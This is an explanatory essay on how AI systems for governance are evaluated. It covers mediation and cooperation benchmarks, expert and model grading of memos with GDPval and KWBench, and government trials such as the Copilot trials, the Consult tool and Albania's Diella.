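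In Anthropic's Project Deal, some participants asked for tough bargaining and others for friendliness. Aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on sales or prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices of people who gave them. Instructions mattered a great deal in the MIT competition, but the two results can both be right. Anthropic's agents traded cheap goods among colleagues based on a short interview, while the competition attracted people who spent days refining their prompts. Project Deal's sample was also so small that a modest effect could have gone undetected, and its participants had volunteered to try their own employer's product.

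### The Habermas Machine

A mediator doesn't take sides, so evaluators usually judge it by asking the parties whether they approve of the result. The best-known experiment of this kind tested the Habermas Machine, a system that helps small groups find common ground on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported the experiment in *Science* in 2024.

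Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe how it works:

1. Each member of the group writes a short opinion with reasons.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements, for example 32.
3. A second model predicts from each person's opinion how that person would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects the statements to show the group.
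5. The members rank these statements and write criticisms of the winner.
6. The system drafts and selects revised statements in the same way, and the members rank those too. They finally choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The whole process took about 15 minutes per question. The researchers tested the system with parts removed and found that the simulated election in steps 3 and 4 contributed most to the statements' popularity.

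To see what an election adds, suppose five people rank three statements. Two prefer A, then B, then C; two prefer C, then B, then A; and one prefers B, then A, then C. A count of first choices would leave A and C tied. The kind of voting rule that the Habermas Machine uses would choose B, because three of the five people prefer it to A and three prefer it to C.

In experiments with more than 5,000 people in Britain, participants compared the AI system's statements with those of human mediators. About 56 per cent preferred the AI's, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). The system took seconds and the human mediators several minutes. Criticism and revision raised approval further. Groups were less divided afterwards. The researchers repeated their findings with a representative sample of the British population.

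A majority of 56 per cent is a modest lead, and the human mediators were other participants, not professionals. The AI had also learned from many earlier participants' ratings which statements people tend to like, and the experiment judged statements by how much people liked them. The human mediators had no comparable training. The comparison is good evidence that the system can write statements that groups endorse, but it doesn't show how the system would compare with an experienced mediator who can ask questions, speak to each party alone and notice that somebody has gone quiet. Tessler and colleagues say that gathering opinions and managing live discussion are outside the system's role.

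The system also has to weigh minority views against majority views. The first statements reflected both roughly in proportion to the size of each group, but the revised ones gave the minority extra weight. Whether this is a fault depends on the goal, as it did for the parliamentary resolutions in PoliCon. An earlier version of the system let its designers choose between utilitarian and Rawlsian goals similar to PoliCon's.

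### What approval on the day leaves out

Some critics object to making agreement the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarises an argument by Volpe (2025) that optimising for consensus may conflict with Habermas's own theory, in which deliberation need not be steered towards agreement. Palomo Hernández (2025) adds that the choice of what to optimise, the training data and the method of combining opinions all reflect a view of what deliberation is for. An evaluator who accepts these criticisms could instead measure, for example, whether people can fairly state an opponent's reasons after the discussion, even if they still disagree.

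People may also approve of a statement because it is too vague to settle their disagreement. If shopkeepers and residents disagree about parking charges, both might endorse "charges should be fair and support a thriving town centre". To check for this, evaluators could separately ask several officials who hadn't attended what charge the statement implies. If their answers were very different, the group hadn't agreed on much.

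Approval also does not show whether an agreement lasts. The participants in the 2024 experiments gave their final preference at the end of the session, when the arguments were fresh and they had just spent time on the statement. Evaluators could contact them again six months later and ask for their opinion before showing them the statement. In real disputes, evaluators could record whether each party kept its promises and whether the conflict returned. Mediators often settle small disputes, such as those over unpaid invoices or noise between neighbours, and these would supply enough cases.

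A party may keep to an unfair agreement because it is too weak to challenge the terms, so a lasting agreement isn't always a sign of good mediation. Evaluators would need to ask why an agreement held, as well as how long it lasted.

Approval ratings also cover only the people who took part. If shopkeepers and residents settle the parking charges while the night-shift nurses are asleep, the ratings won't reflect the nurses' objections. The Habermas Machine predicts preferences from written opinions, so it can't predict the preferences of someone who didn't write one. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out that the system also doesn't inform participants and assumes they already know the issue. A group could therefore unanimously endorse a statement based on a shared mistake.

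In early 2025, Warren County in Kentucky held an online consultation about its future. Residents proposed ideas and voted on each other's through Pol.is, a system that groups people by how they vote, and a Google unit used language models to summarise the results. Nearly 8,000 people took part, in a county of well over 130,000. Even a perfect summary of the participants' views could misrepresent the county if those who didn't take part wanted something different.

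*Habermolt* (2026) observes that AI mediators can handle thousands of opinions, but people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion moves on. It proposes giving each person an AI representative that deliberates for them, which would let busy people take part. Because opinions can change during a discussion, evaluators would also have to measure whether the representative reaches the conclusion the person would have reached. They could have some people follow the same discussion themselves and compare their conclusions with those of their representatives. Anthropic's duplicate snowboard suggests that a short interview may not tell an agent enough about the person it represents.

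### Sharing a resource

Cooperation among AI agents is easier to score because a simulation can show whether a shared resource survives. The standard example is GovSim, which Piatti, Jin and colleagues introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). In its fishing version, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes of fish. Each month they decide how much to catch and then discuss it. The remaining stock then doubles, up to the lake's limit. The game ends early if the stock falls almost to nothing, and a group survives if the fish last 12 months.

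If each agent catches 10 tonnes, 50 remain and grow back to 100, so the group can keep fishing forever. If each catches 12, the stock regrows to only 80 tonnes for the second month and 40 for the third, when the agents empty the lake. One agent can cause the same collapse by catching 20 tonnes every month while the other four stick to 10. The survival measure would give all five agents the same result, even though only one overfished.

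Survival is also a poor measure of how well the group managed the lake. Five agents who caught one tonne each would survive while wasting most of the available fish. They would also survive if one agent took 46 tonnes and the others took one each. GovSim therefore also measures the total catch and how equally the agents share it.

Most of the 2024 models failed to sustain the resource, and even the best succeeded in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. Groups did better when the researchers prompted them to consider what would happen if everyone acted the same way. These scores are now out of date. All five agents in the main experiments also used the same model, so the results show how a model cooperates with copies of itself. Agents from several companies might manage a fishery quite differently.

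The Concordia contest, for which Smith and colleagues designed their resident and visitor groups, tested cooperation with strangers. Twenty-five teams submitted agents in 2024. Every agent used the same small language model, Gemma 2, so the teams competed only on the harness around it. The agents faced five kinds of situation:

- friends choosing a pub;
- merchants haggling over fruit;
- workers deciding whether to strike;
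- villages forming an alliance against raiders;
- reality-show contestants playing games of trust.

The agents averaged 0.426 on a scale from the worst possible score to the best. Only five did significantly better than the organisers' baseline, a simple "rational" agent. Several teams reported much higher scores in the practice situations than in the 14 hidden ones, so an evaluation that used only the practice set would have overstated how well the agents cooperate.

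Smith and colleagues labelled each situation in advance with the skills it seemed to need, and scores were lower where the labels included persuasion, negotiation or coordination. They take this as a sign that the contest measures those skills. The evidence is weaker than it looks because the labels overlap with the kinds of situation. The persuasion label, for example, applies to every kind except haggling, so a low score for persuasion may mean only that haggling was easier for some other reason. Separating the effect of persuasion from the effect of the situation would take pairs of situations that differ only in whether anyone needs persuading.

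In the more recent *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), groups of language models negotiated over several rounds and reached agreement between 31 and 53 per cent of the time, depending on the conditions. That is far below the 98 per cent for pairs of customers and suppliers, although the models and rules also differed. The study finds a gap between judging partners correctly and reaching agreement with them. In one of its two settings, agents without the study's trust mechanism agreed 47 per cent of the time and those in the best condition 53 per cent, with overlapping margins of error. A model could therefore score well on an evaluation that only tests whether it can identify reliable partners, even if that skill barely improves its rate of agreement.

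## Expert grading of advice and plans

Evaluators have less to measure in a memo than in a negotiation, which ends in a deal, so they usually ask people who do the same work to read the memo and judge it. The grades come back within days, but their accuracy depends on whether the graders can tell good advice from advice that merely reads well.

Suppose a transport ministry wants to know whether a model can match its officials at writing memos on questions such as lowering a speed limit. A careful evaluation has five steps:

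1. The evaluators collect real requests from past ministers, with the files that officials had at the time. Invented requests are usually tidier.
2. Before seeing any answers, they write a *rubric*, a list of criteria for scoring an open-ended answer. "Does the memo estimate how many deaths a lower limit would prevent, and give a source?" works better than "Is the memo well argued?", because graders are more likely to interpret it in the same way.
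3. They hide from the graders whether a person or a model wrote each memo.
4. They have officials answer the same requests from the same files, to provide a human baseline.
5. At least two graders mark each memo separately, and the evaluators report how far the marks agree.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of memos that two graders give the same verdict. But two graders who each pass nearly every memo will agree on most of them by chance. *Cohen's kappa*, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this. Here are invented verdicts on 100 memos.

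| | Grader B: fit to send | Grader B: not fit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A: fit to send | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Grader A: not fit | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The graders agree on 80 memos, so the observed agreement pₒ is 0.80. Each grader passes 80 per cent of the memos. If they did so at random, both would pass a memo 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent of the time and both would reject it 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent of the time, so the agreement expected by chance, pₑ, is 0.68. Kappa is

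κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. B passed half of the memos that A rejected, even though the two graders agreed on 80 per cent of memos overall. If each grader had passed only 50 of the 100 memos, the same 80 per cent agreement would have given a kappa of 0.6.

A high kappa means that the graders agree, but not that their grades measure what they are meant to, since both graders may be rewarding fluent prose. Careful graders can also disagree because they have different priorities. One engineer may care more about deaths and another about journey times. A detailed rubric would make them agree more, partly because its author would decide which matters more.

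### GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) applied much of this procedure to 44 occupations. OpenAI recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to turn pieces of their own work into tasks. Each task has a request, often reference files, and the professional's own deliverable, such as a report, spreadsheet or set of slides. The full set has 1,320 tasks, but the main results come from the 220 that OpenAI published. These take a professional about seven hours on average.

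Other professionals in the same occupation then ranked unlabelled deliverables by people and models. Each model answered every request three times, and three graders judged each answer, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison takes over an hour, so testing one model takes about 2,000 hours of expert time.

The blinding was imperfect. For example, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes called itself Grok. The graders also gave an overall preference instead of scoring against a rubric, so appearance as well as substance could affect the result. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the original test, stood out for formatting and layout, while GPT-5 stood out for accuracy. A prompt that mostly told GPT-5 to check its formatting raised its win rate by 5 percentage points.

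Pairs of experts agreed 71 per cent of the time, counting a tie against a win as half an agreement. Patwardhan and colleagues considered kappa less suitable because their three verdicts (worse, tied, better) have an order, although a weighted version of kappa exists for such scales. As a rough guide, if graders never called a tie and chose the model half the time, chance alone would produce 50 per cent agreement, and 71 per cent would correspond to a kappa of 0.42. When other experts regraded tasks that GPT-5 had lost, they rated its work better than the human's 23 per cent of the time. One expert's verdict on one memo is therefore weak evidence, but an average over hundreds of comparisons is much more reliable, as long as the graders don't share a bias.

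The scores have risen quickly. In the original test, graders rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than the expert's in 47.6 per cent of cases. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* gives these figures for 2026 models.

| Model | Wins or ties against experts |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |

Counting ties as successes slightly inflates the models' scores. If a model and an expert were equally good and graders called 20 per cent of comparisons a tie, the model would win 40 per cent and score 60 per cent. But GPT-5.5 would have to tie in about 70 per cent of its comparisons to get its score by being only as good as the experts. A more serious concern is that OpenAI built the benchmark and published the scores of both its own models and its rivals'. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of its next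 flagship model, lists no GDPval score.

The testing company Artificial Analysis runs a version that covers newer models and gives them chess-style ratings by comparing them with each other. In late November 2026, its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. The margins of error are about 26 points, so the top three are effectively tied.

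These ratings don't show how the models compare with people, because no human expert has a rating on the scale. Ratings from different versions can't be compared with each other either, since Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the scale's fixed point in September. In an earlier version, another model judged the work, according to *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns From Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks*.

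For governance, the kind of task matters more than the overall score. GDPval's government sector covers compliance officers, police supervisors, administrative managers, social workers and recreation workers. In 2025, the strongest models were already close to the experts in this sector. But the published set has only five tasks per occupation, so the sector's result is based on 25 tasks. If each task counted as a single trial, the margin of error would be about 20 percentage points either way.

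The five occupations do not include policy advisers or diplomats. GDPval also leaves out work that depends on talking to other people, tacit knowledge or access to personal data. Its prompts give the full context, and when Patwardhan and colleagues cut them to 42 per cent of their length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out what was missing. A minister who asks only for something on speed limits by Thursday gives even less context than the shortened prompts.

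### KWBench and the wrong problem

An adviser also has to notice when a request conceals a different problem. *KWBench* (Maloo, April 2026) tested 16 models on this skill with 223 professional tasks. Each task contains a hidden problem, such as a consultant recommending further work that the same consultant would be paid to do. The prompt asks for an ordinary deliverable and gives no hint of the problem.

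In one task, a manager needs a performance improvement plan for a senior engineer whose behaviour has driven three colleagues to resign. According to the files, he once sued an employer for wrongful dismissal, and he alone understands three critical systems. A conventional plan would set goals such as taking part in code reviews, but if he missed them, he could argue in court that his colleagues had refused to cooperate. The rubric therefore requires goals he can meet by himself, documentation of his systems, and a plan that would stand up as legal evidence. Every leading model wrote a conventional plan and scored zero.

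Each rubric has about five mandatory criteria, five "good-to-have" and five "ideal". An answer that fails any mandatory criterion scores zero. Otherwise,

score = 0.40 + 0.35g + 0.25i

where g and i are the shares of good-to-have and ideal criteria that it meets. An answer that meets every mandatory criterion, four of the five good-to-have and two of the five ideal scores 0.40 + 0.28 + 0.10 = 0.78. Without the gate, a thorough answer to the wrong question could earn a decent mark. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, met about 60 per cent of the good-to-have criteria on tasks where it scored zero.

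Claude Opus 4.6 was also the best model overall, passing the gate on 27.9 per cent of tasks and averaging 22.6 per cent with zeros included. GPT-5.4 came second, with a pass rate of 21.1 per cent and an average of 17.7 per cent. Both models now have successors, so these low scores are weak evidence of what current systems can do.

The best model's 27.9 per cent doesn't mean that it misread nearly three-quarters of the tasks, because an answer that fails any mandatory criterion scores zero. A model with an independent 77.5 per cent chance of meeting each of five mandatory criteria would meet all five only 28 per cent of the time. This rule also magnifies grading errors. Gemini 3 Flash alone judged every criterion, and if it wrongly failed 5 per cent of them, about 23 per cent of perfect answers would score zero.

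Maloo argues that the gate isolates recognition, because answers that pass it score about the same across models. But any strict filter would let through mostly good answers. A better check would be to run the same tasks with a hint about the hidden problem, which Maloo proposes but hasn't done.

KWBench also has no human baseline, so nobody knows how many experienced managers would pass. Some of its traps are debatable. For example, it treats a buyer's 48-hour deadline for accepting an offer as a sign that the buyer thinks the company is worth more than the offer. That is often a good guess, but the buyer may have another purchase lined up. A model that gave both explanations equal weight might be the better adviser and still fail. A second expert needs to review the mandatory criteria and be free to reject them.

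### When the better-written answer is wrong

The models tested on KWBench produced polished work on the wrong problem. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a 2023 field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, shows what can happen when people rely on such work. The researchers gave business tasks to 758 staff of Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy, some with access to GPT-4 and others without AI. On a set of product-development tasks, GPT-4 helped its users work faster and produce better work.

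For another task, the researchers designed a case that GPT-4 was likely to get wrong. The consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with staff. The spreadsheet alone pointed to a wrong answer, but a careful reading of the interviews would correct it. About 84 per cent of those without AI chose the right brand. Those with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to do so, yet graders rated their write-ups higher.

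GPT-4 is long out of date, and a current model might solve that case easily, but the experiment is still useful evidence about graders. The researchers could separate correctness from the quality of the write-up only because the case had a right answer. Most policy memos don't have one, so a grader would see the better write-up but could not tell that the recommendation was wrong.

More recent evidence suggests the danger may have grown. In a June 2026 preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues from Britain's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford reported that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters. It was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

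If AI argues a case better than human experts do, graders will probably give an equally good recommendation a higher mark when AI writes it up. Blinding doesn't prevent this, because it hides only the author's name. The preprint doesn't establish how large the effect would be, since a grader looking for mistakes is in a different position from a member of the public deciding whether to donate. Persuasiveness is also part of an adviser's job, as long as the advice is sound.

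Evaluators could reduce the effect by having an editor put every memo into the same plain format, with the recommendation first and then a list of claims and sources. This would weaken some good memos, particularly those whose strength is in how they connect the facts.

The same weakness affects estimates of how much time AI saves. In GDPval, GPT-5 finished its work about 90 times faster than the experts. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated that if an expert reviewed each result and redid any that fell short, the process would be only 1.12 times faster than working without AI. Even that small gain assumes that the reviewer correctly identifies which results fall short. Police forces' AI strategies rely mainly on expert evaluation and human oversight as safeguards. Relins and Birks argue that both depend on assumptions that no longer hold for general-purpose AI.

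### Models as graders

Evaluators increasingly use models as graders because expert time is expensive. Much of the early evidence comes from business plans. Allen and McDonald summarise a 2024 study by Csaszar and colleagues, in which GPT-3.5's scores for start-up strategies correlated at 0.52 with expert judges' scores, meaning that the experts' scores accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in the model's.

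Doshi and colleagues (2025) had groups of AI models make pairwise comparisons of 60 AI-generated business models, and then of 60 real plans from a university competition. Individual AI models were often inconsistent and biased, but their combined rankings resembled those of human experts.

Combining graders helps when their mistakes differ. If five graders each choose the better plan 65 per cent of the time and err independently, the majority will be right 76 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent if they all make the same mistakes. Model graders trained on similar text probably fall somewhere in between.

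As with the war games, agreement with experts doesn't show that the highly ranked start-ups would have succeeded. Csaszar and colleagues found that evaluators slightly preferred business plans edited by GPT-3.5 over those written by people, by 0.14 standard deviations. The editing may have improved the ideas or only the prose.

Model graders have some well-known biases. Zheng and colleagues found in 2023 that models judging pairs of chatbot answers tended to favour the first answer and the longer one. Evaluators can correct for order by showing the model each pair in both orders. Length is harder to correct for, because a longer memo may be more complete.

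Models also tend to prefer their own work. OpenAI trained a grader based on GPT-5 for GDPval, and it agreed with human experts 66 per cent of the time, close to the 71 per cent rate at which experts agreed with each other. But it agreed with experts less often when judging OpenAI's more capable models. Agreement was highest for weak models, because their work is plainly worse than an expert's. A model grader is therefore least reliable for comparing the best systems with each other or with people, which is where evaluators most need it. Patwardhan and colleagues don't consider the automated grader a full substitute for human experts.

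Newer tests split grading into smaller judgements. In KWBench, the judge sees one answer and one criterion at a time and replies only pass or fail, so good formatting can't make up for a missed trap. Artificial Analysis runs a legal benchmark of 120 private tasks in which three judges grade each document one criterion at a time. A separate check compares the document with its sources, and work that contains a serious invented fact gets no credit even if it meets every other criterion. These designs make individual judgements easier to verify, but someone still has to choose the criteria.

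### Testing the graders

Evaluators can measure how often graders miss mistakes by planting errors in the documents being graded. Suppose the transport ministry adds 20 errors to a batch of memos, and the graders find 12 of them, or 60 per cent. They also find nine genuine errors. If genuine errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the memos contained about 15 (9 / 0.6), and the graders missed about six. But with only 20 planted errors, the graders' true detection rate could be anywhere from about 36 to 81 per cent.

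The estimate will also be too optimistic if the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, as a wrong casualty figure usually is. The ministry should therefore plant omissions too, for example by deleting the paragraph warning that the police lack the staff to enforce a lower limit. It should also avoid drawing attention to what it plants. Maloo found that some of KWBench's files gave away the answer, including one that called a contract term "Surprisingly loose", and rewrote them. Graders who know about the planted errors may also read more carefully than they would in their normal work.

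The same approach can show how much writing style affects the marks. The ministry could take a memo with a known flaw, have someone polish the wording without changing the content, and give the two versions to different graders. If the polished version gets higher marks for the soundness of its advice, the graders are rewarding style.

Some past decisions have a known result, for instance because a government tested a policy in a randomised trial. Evaluators can give a model and some officials the files from before the trial and ask each for a memo recommending an option. They hide the result from the graders too, to avoid outcome bias. Afterwards they can check how often each adviser chose the option that worked, and whether the graders gave those memos higher marks. If the graders didn't, the evaluators should stop relying on the marks.

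Such cases are hard to find in large numbers. If highly marked memos were right 70 per cent of the time and the others 50 per cent, showing the difference reliably would take about 91 memos of each kind, by the same formula as for treaties, and each memo would need to concern a different decision. To avoid contamination, evaluators also need to use unpublished or very recent trials and switch off web access. Policies that a government can test in a trial are unlike treaties and crises, so graders who do well on them could still be poor judges of diplomacy.

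When nobody knows the result, evaluators can have one critic attack the memo and another defend it before the grader decides. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) tested a version of this with questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. Human judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time after a debate between two models, compared with 60 per cent without one. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, which suggests that persuasion does less harm when both sides are persuasive.

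But those questions had right answers, and the debaters could quote the story to prove a point. A debate over a speed limit may depend on how many minutes of driving time a life is worth, which the debaters can't settle by quoting a text. Both critics may also overlook the same thing, especially if they are copies of one model.

Graders can also mark some of the memos again after a few weeks, without seeing their earlier marks. If an engineer passes a memo in March and fails it in May, the disagreement can't come from different values or training, so evaluators learn how much of the variation between graders is noise. A well-written argument may also be less impressive on a second reading. But regrading a fifth of the comparisons in a test the size of GDPval would take another 400 hours, and graders may remember the more striking memos.

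If the ministry waits longer, it can ask the people who used the memo what the memo left out, although by then outcome bias may affect their answers.

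## Trials inside governments

Experts can grade a memo without anyone acting on it. Once a government gives an AI to its own officials, it can measure how their work changes. The design of the trial determines how much of that change it can attribute to the AI.

Suppose a government buys goods as different as school meals and road salt through 40 purchasing offices. It wants to try an AI that reads the bids for each contract and recommends a winner. Officials estimate the cost of each contract before they invite bids, so evaluators can track the winning price as a share of that estimate.

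### Five designs, from weakest to strongest

In a *user survey*, evaluators ask the officials whether the AI helps. Surveys cost little and can show which tasks officials use the AI for and why some stop using it. But an official who reports saving 20 minutes a day is guessing how long the work would have taken without the AI, and keen users are more likely to respond. A survey also can't show whether the AI led to cheaper contracts, because the evaluators haven't examined the contracts.

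A *before-and-after comparison* uses the offices' records. Winning bids might have averaged 96 per cent of the estimate in the year before the offices started using the AI and 91 per cent in the three months after. The AI could have caused that fall, but so could cheaper fuel, a new rule on advertising contracts, or a return to normal after an unusually expensive year.

Evaluators can also *run the AI alongside officials* without acting on its advice. The AI recommends a winner for each live contract, the officials choose without seeing the recommendation, and the evaluators compare the two choices. The AI and the officials choose from the same bids, so cheaper fuel can't explain a difference between them, and a bad recommendation does no harm. When they disagree, only the officials' chosen bidder delivers the school meals, so nobody learns how the AI's choice would have done. This design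 also can't show whether officials would follow bad recommendations or ignore good ones.

In a *staggered introduction*, every office gets the AI, but at different times. If ten offices start in January and the rest wait, evaluators can compare the two groups over the same months.

| Winning price as a share of the estimate | Ten offices with the AI | Thirty offices still waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Last year | 96% | 97% |
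| January to March | 91% | 94% |
| Change | −5 points | −3 points |

Fuel got cheaper for everyone, so the evaluators attribute only the extra 2 points to the AI. This assumes that prices in the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which may not be true if the best-run offices volunteered to go first. Choosing the order by lottery removes this bias. But the comparison ends once the last office has the AI, so effects that take years to appear will be hard to attribute to it.

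In *random assignment*, evaluators choose by lot which contracts or offices get the AI and which go without it for the whole trial. Apart from chance, the groups then differ only in whether they have the AI, so evaluators can attribute the difference in results to it. They should compare all the offices assigned the AI with all those that weren't, even if some never used it, because the offices that chose to use it may have been better run anyway.

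Evaluators can randomly assign individual contracts to be handled with or without the AI. This gives them more cases than assigning whole offices, but officials may apply what they learn from the AI to the contracts handled without it. Assigning whole offices prevents most of this, though contracts within one office aren't independent. Even a well-run randomised trial may end before suppliers learn to write bids that the AI favours.

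### How few governments measure results

The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) draws on a survey of 36 member countries, most of them rich democracies. All but one use AI somewhere in government, and 13 use it in policymaking. Only 10 report having studied the impact, financial or otherwise, of any use of AI, even though studies of expected results counted as well as studies of actual ones. Four countries had measured the impact across a whole sector of government, and six across government as a whole.

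Half of the countries nevertheless said that they consider evidence of potential efficiency or cost savings when deciding whether to adopt AI. They may be relying on other countries' trials or, more worryingly, on suppliers' figures. The OECD questions whether this evidence is robust and whether expectations and pressure drive adoption more than demonstrated value does.

The answers cover 2023 and 2024, so the position may have improved since, and they leave out Germany and the United States. The figure of 10 includes studies of any quality, so fewer countries will have used a strong design. The OECD's *Implementation challenges that hinder the strategic use of AI in government* had already found that many government AI projects remain pilots. Poor measurement is probably part of the reason, because a government that can't tell whether a pilot worked will struggle to justify expanding it.

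### Minutes saved by Copilot

Britain is one of the countries that have started to measure how AI performs in government work. Much of its evidence concerns Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office programs. The largest trial gave it to 20,000 civil servants in 13 departments between September and December 2024. They reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 6 per cent of a standard working day (Werner, 2025, *UK Government Trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot Shows Promising Productivity Gains*). In the UK Government's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment*, 82 per cent of users said they wouldn't want to go back to working without it.

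The second figure is a reason to be careful with the first, because people who want to keep a tool have an incentive to report that it saves time, even if they don't exaggerate deliberately.

The Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own share of the licences in more depth. It gave Copilot to 1,000 staff for three months, about 70 per cent of them volunteers and 30 per cent chosen at random. Thomas and Woolgar (2025) explain in *Discover DBT's M365 Copilot evaluation report* that the department wanted to know what staff used the tool for, whether it saved them time and whether they liked it. The evaluators combined usage data with diaries, interviews and exercises in which they watched people work. About 300 participants agreed to let the evaluators analyse their data, according to Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost*.

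Most uses of Copilot saved a little time, and writing saved the most. Staff made slides over seven minutes faster on average, but the slides were worse and needed correcting. Scheduling and image generation took longer with Copilot. The Department for Business and Trade attributed the extra time mainly to poor output and to extra work that staff did only because they had Copilot. The department found no evidence that the time savings had improved productivity, and people in a control group hadn't noticed their colleagues becoming more productive.

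Both findings can be true. For example, an official might save 15 minutes on a draft, then spend 6 correcting it and 5 generating an unnecessary picture for it. In a survey about drafting, the official might report saving 15 minutes, but the net saving is only 4.

Civil Service World's *Copilot* (2025) reported the result under a headline about "no productivity improvement", which overstates the evidence. The department itself said the study had no counterfactual, so the study had little chance of detecting a modest gain. Asking colleagues whether they've noticed a change is also a crude test, since few people would notice a colleague getting 5 per cent more done.

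The department could have learned more from the licences it gave out at random. It used the draw to make its sample more representative. If it had also measured the work of staff who were in the draw but didn't get a licence, it would have had a small randomised trial at little extra cost.

In January 2026, another department, the Department for Work and Pensions, published a follow-up, *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial*, covering 3,549 staff who had the tool from October 2024 to March 2025. The department surveyed users and a comparison group and analysed the answers statistically. It found an average saving of 19 minutes a day (Markson, *Copilot trial*, 2026). Among users, 73 per cent reported better work and 65 per cent said they felt more fulfilled. The trial covered central office staff but not front-line workers such as those in Jobcentres.

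A comparison group makes this a better design than a survey of users alone. Statistical adjustment can account for differences that the survey measured, such as grade, but not for those it missed, such as how organised people already were. The 1,716 users who responded were also fewer than half of the participants. The quality figure is the users' opinion of their own work, and they may judge it poorly, since the consultants who used GPT-4 on the brand case wrote reports that looked better but had more wrong answers.

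The Australian Government's *Evaluation findings* reports that staff in Australia's Copilot trial perceived savings of around an hour a day on a few tasks, including summarising and writing first drafts. Australian staff may have found better uses for the tool, but asking about a few favourable tasks instead of the whole day would also produce a higher figure.

### Sorting consultation responses with Consult

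The British government runs about 600 public consultations a year, and some attract more than 100,000 responses. Officials normally read a sample to draw up a list of themes, then read every response and record which themes it mentions. The government's Consult tool uses AI for both steps. In *Consult Evaluation*, Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025), who work for the government unit that built the tool, tested it on a live Scottish consultation about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures.

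Four Scottish officials first revised the themes that Consult proposed. Consult then assigned themes to every response, and six officials divided the responses between them and corrected its choices. The evaluators treated the corrected version as the right answer and scored Consult against it with the *F1 score*,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of Consult's themes that the official kept, and R is the share of the official's final themes that Consult had found. If Consult assigns themes A and B, and the official adds C, then P is 1, R is 2/3 and F1 is 0.8.

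Consult's labels had an average F1 of 0.76 when compared with officials' labels, and officials left Consult's labels unchanged for 60 per cent of responses. In an earlier evaluation, two officials labelled the same responses. Their labels had an F1 of 0.81 when compared with each other and matched exactly 62 per cent of the time. Makinson and colleagues conclude that Consult differs from officials about as much as officials differ from each other.

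This comparison probably makes Consult look better than it is, because the Scottish officials saw its choices before making their own. An official who finds the ticked boxes plausible will tend to leave them unchanged, and the median response took 23 seconds to check. The figure of 0.81 also comes from a different consultation, which may have been easier or harder to sort. Evaluators could measure the effect of seeing Consult's choices by leaving every box empty on a random tenth of the responses. Makinson and colleagues plan to have two people review each response in future, which would at least provide a human baseline from the same consultation.

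They also argue that the order of the themes matters more to policy than the exact counts, and that corrections had a negligible effect on that order, though the question they chose as an example is less reassuring.

| Theme | Responses according to Consult | Responses after correction |
|---|---|---|
| A | 318 | 250 |
| B | 277 | 329 |
| C | 109 | 142 |

The same three themes stayed at the top on this question, but the public's most common point changed from A to B, so an official who quoted Consult's top theme to a minister would have been wrong. In four of the other five questions, at least one theme moved four or five places. Most themes hardly moved, so the overall ranking was still fairly good.

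Consult was much worse at identifying points that weren't on the list. It used the label "Other" 47 times, while officials used it 793 times. In about a third of the cases where officials added "Other", they replaced "No Reason Given", so Consult had found no reason where an official thought there was one. Some of the officials' labels were mistakes, and many of the missing points were on a longer list that Consult had produced earlier. The omissions still matter because consultations are partly meant to tell the government things it hadn't thought of.

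The UK Government says that officials will always review the themes and how Consult sorts responses into them. The Scottish officials wanted to stop checking every response but weren't yet confident enough in the results to do so. If later users check only a sample, they won't be able to tell from the evaluation of fully checked work how many errors remain in the responses they didn't check.

### Albania's Diella

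Albania appeared to go much further by putting an AI in charge of a whole area of government. In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama gave a ministerial title to Diella, a chatbot that helped people use the state's online services. Its new job was public procurement, the state's buying of goods and services. A video shown to parliament included a promise of decisions free of favouritism and corruption.

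El País (Uruguay)'s *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* reports that a year later, in September 2026, the head of Albania's procurement agency told journalists the project was still in development. Staff had only just finished writing the technical specifications. The government had not named anyone as legally responsible for Diella's decisions, and the opposition had taken that question to the Constitutional Court.

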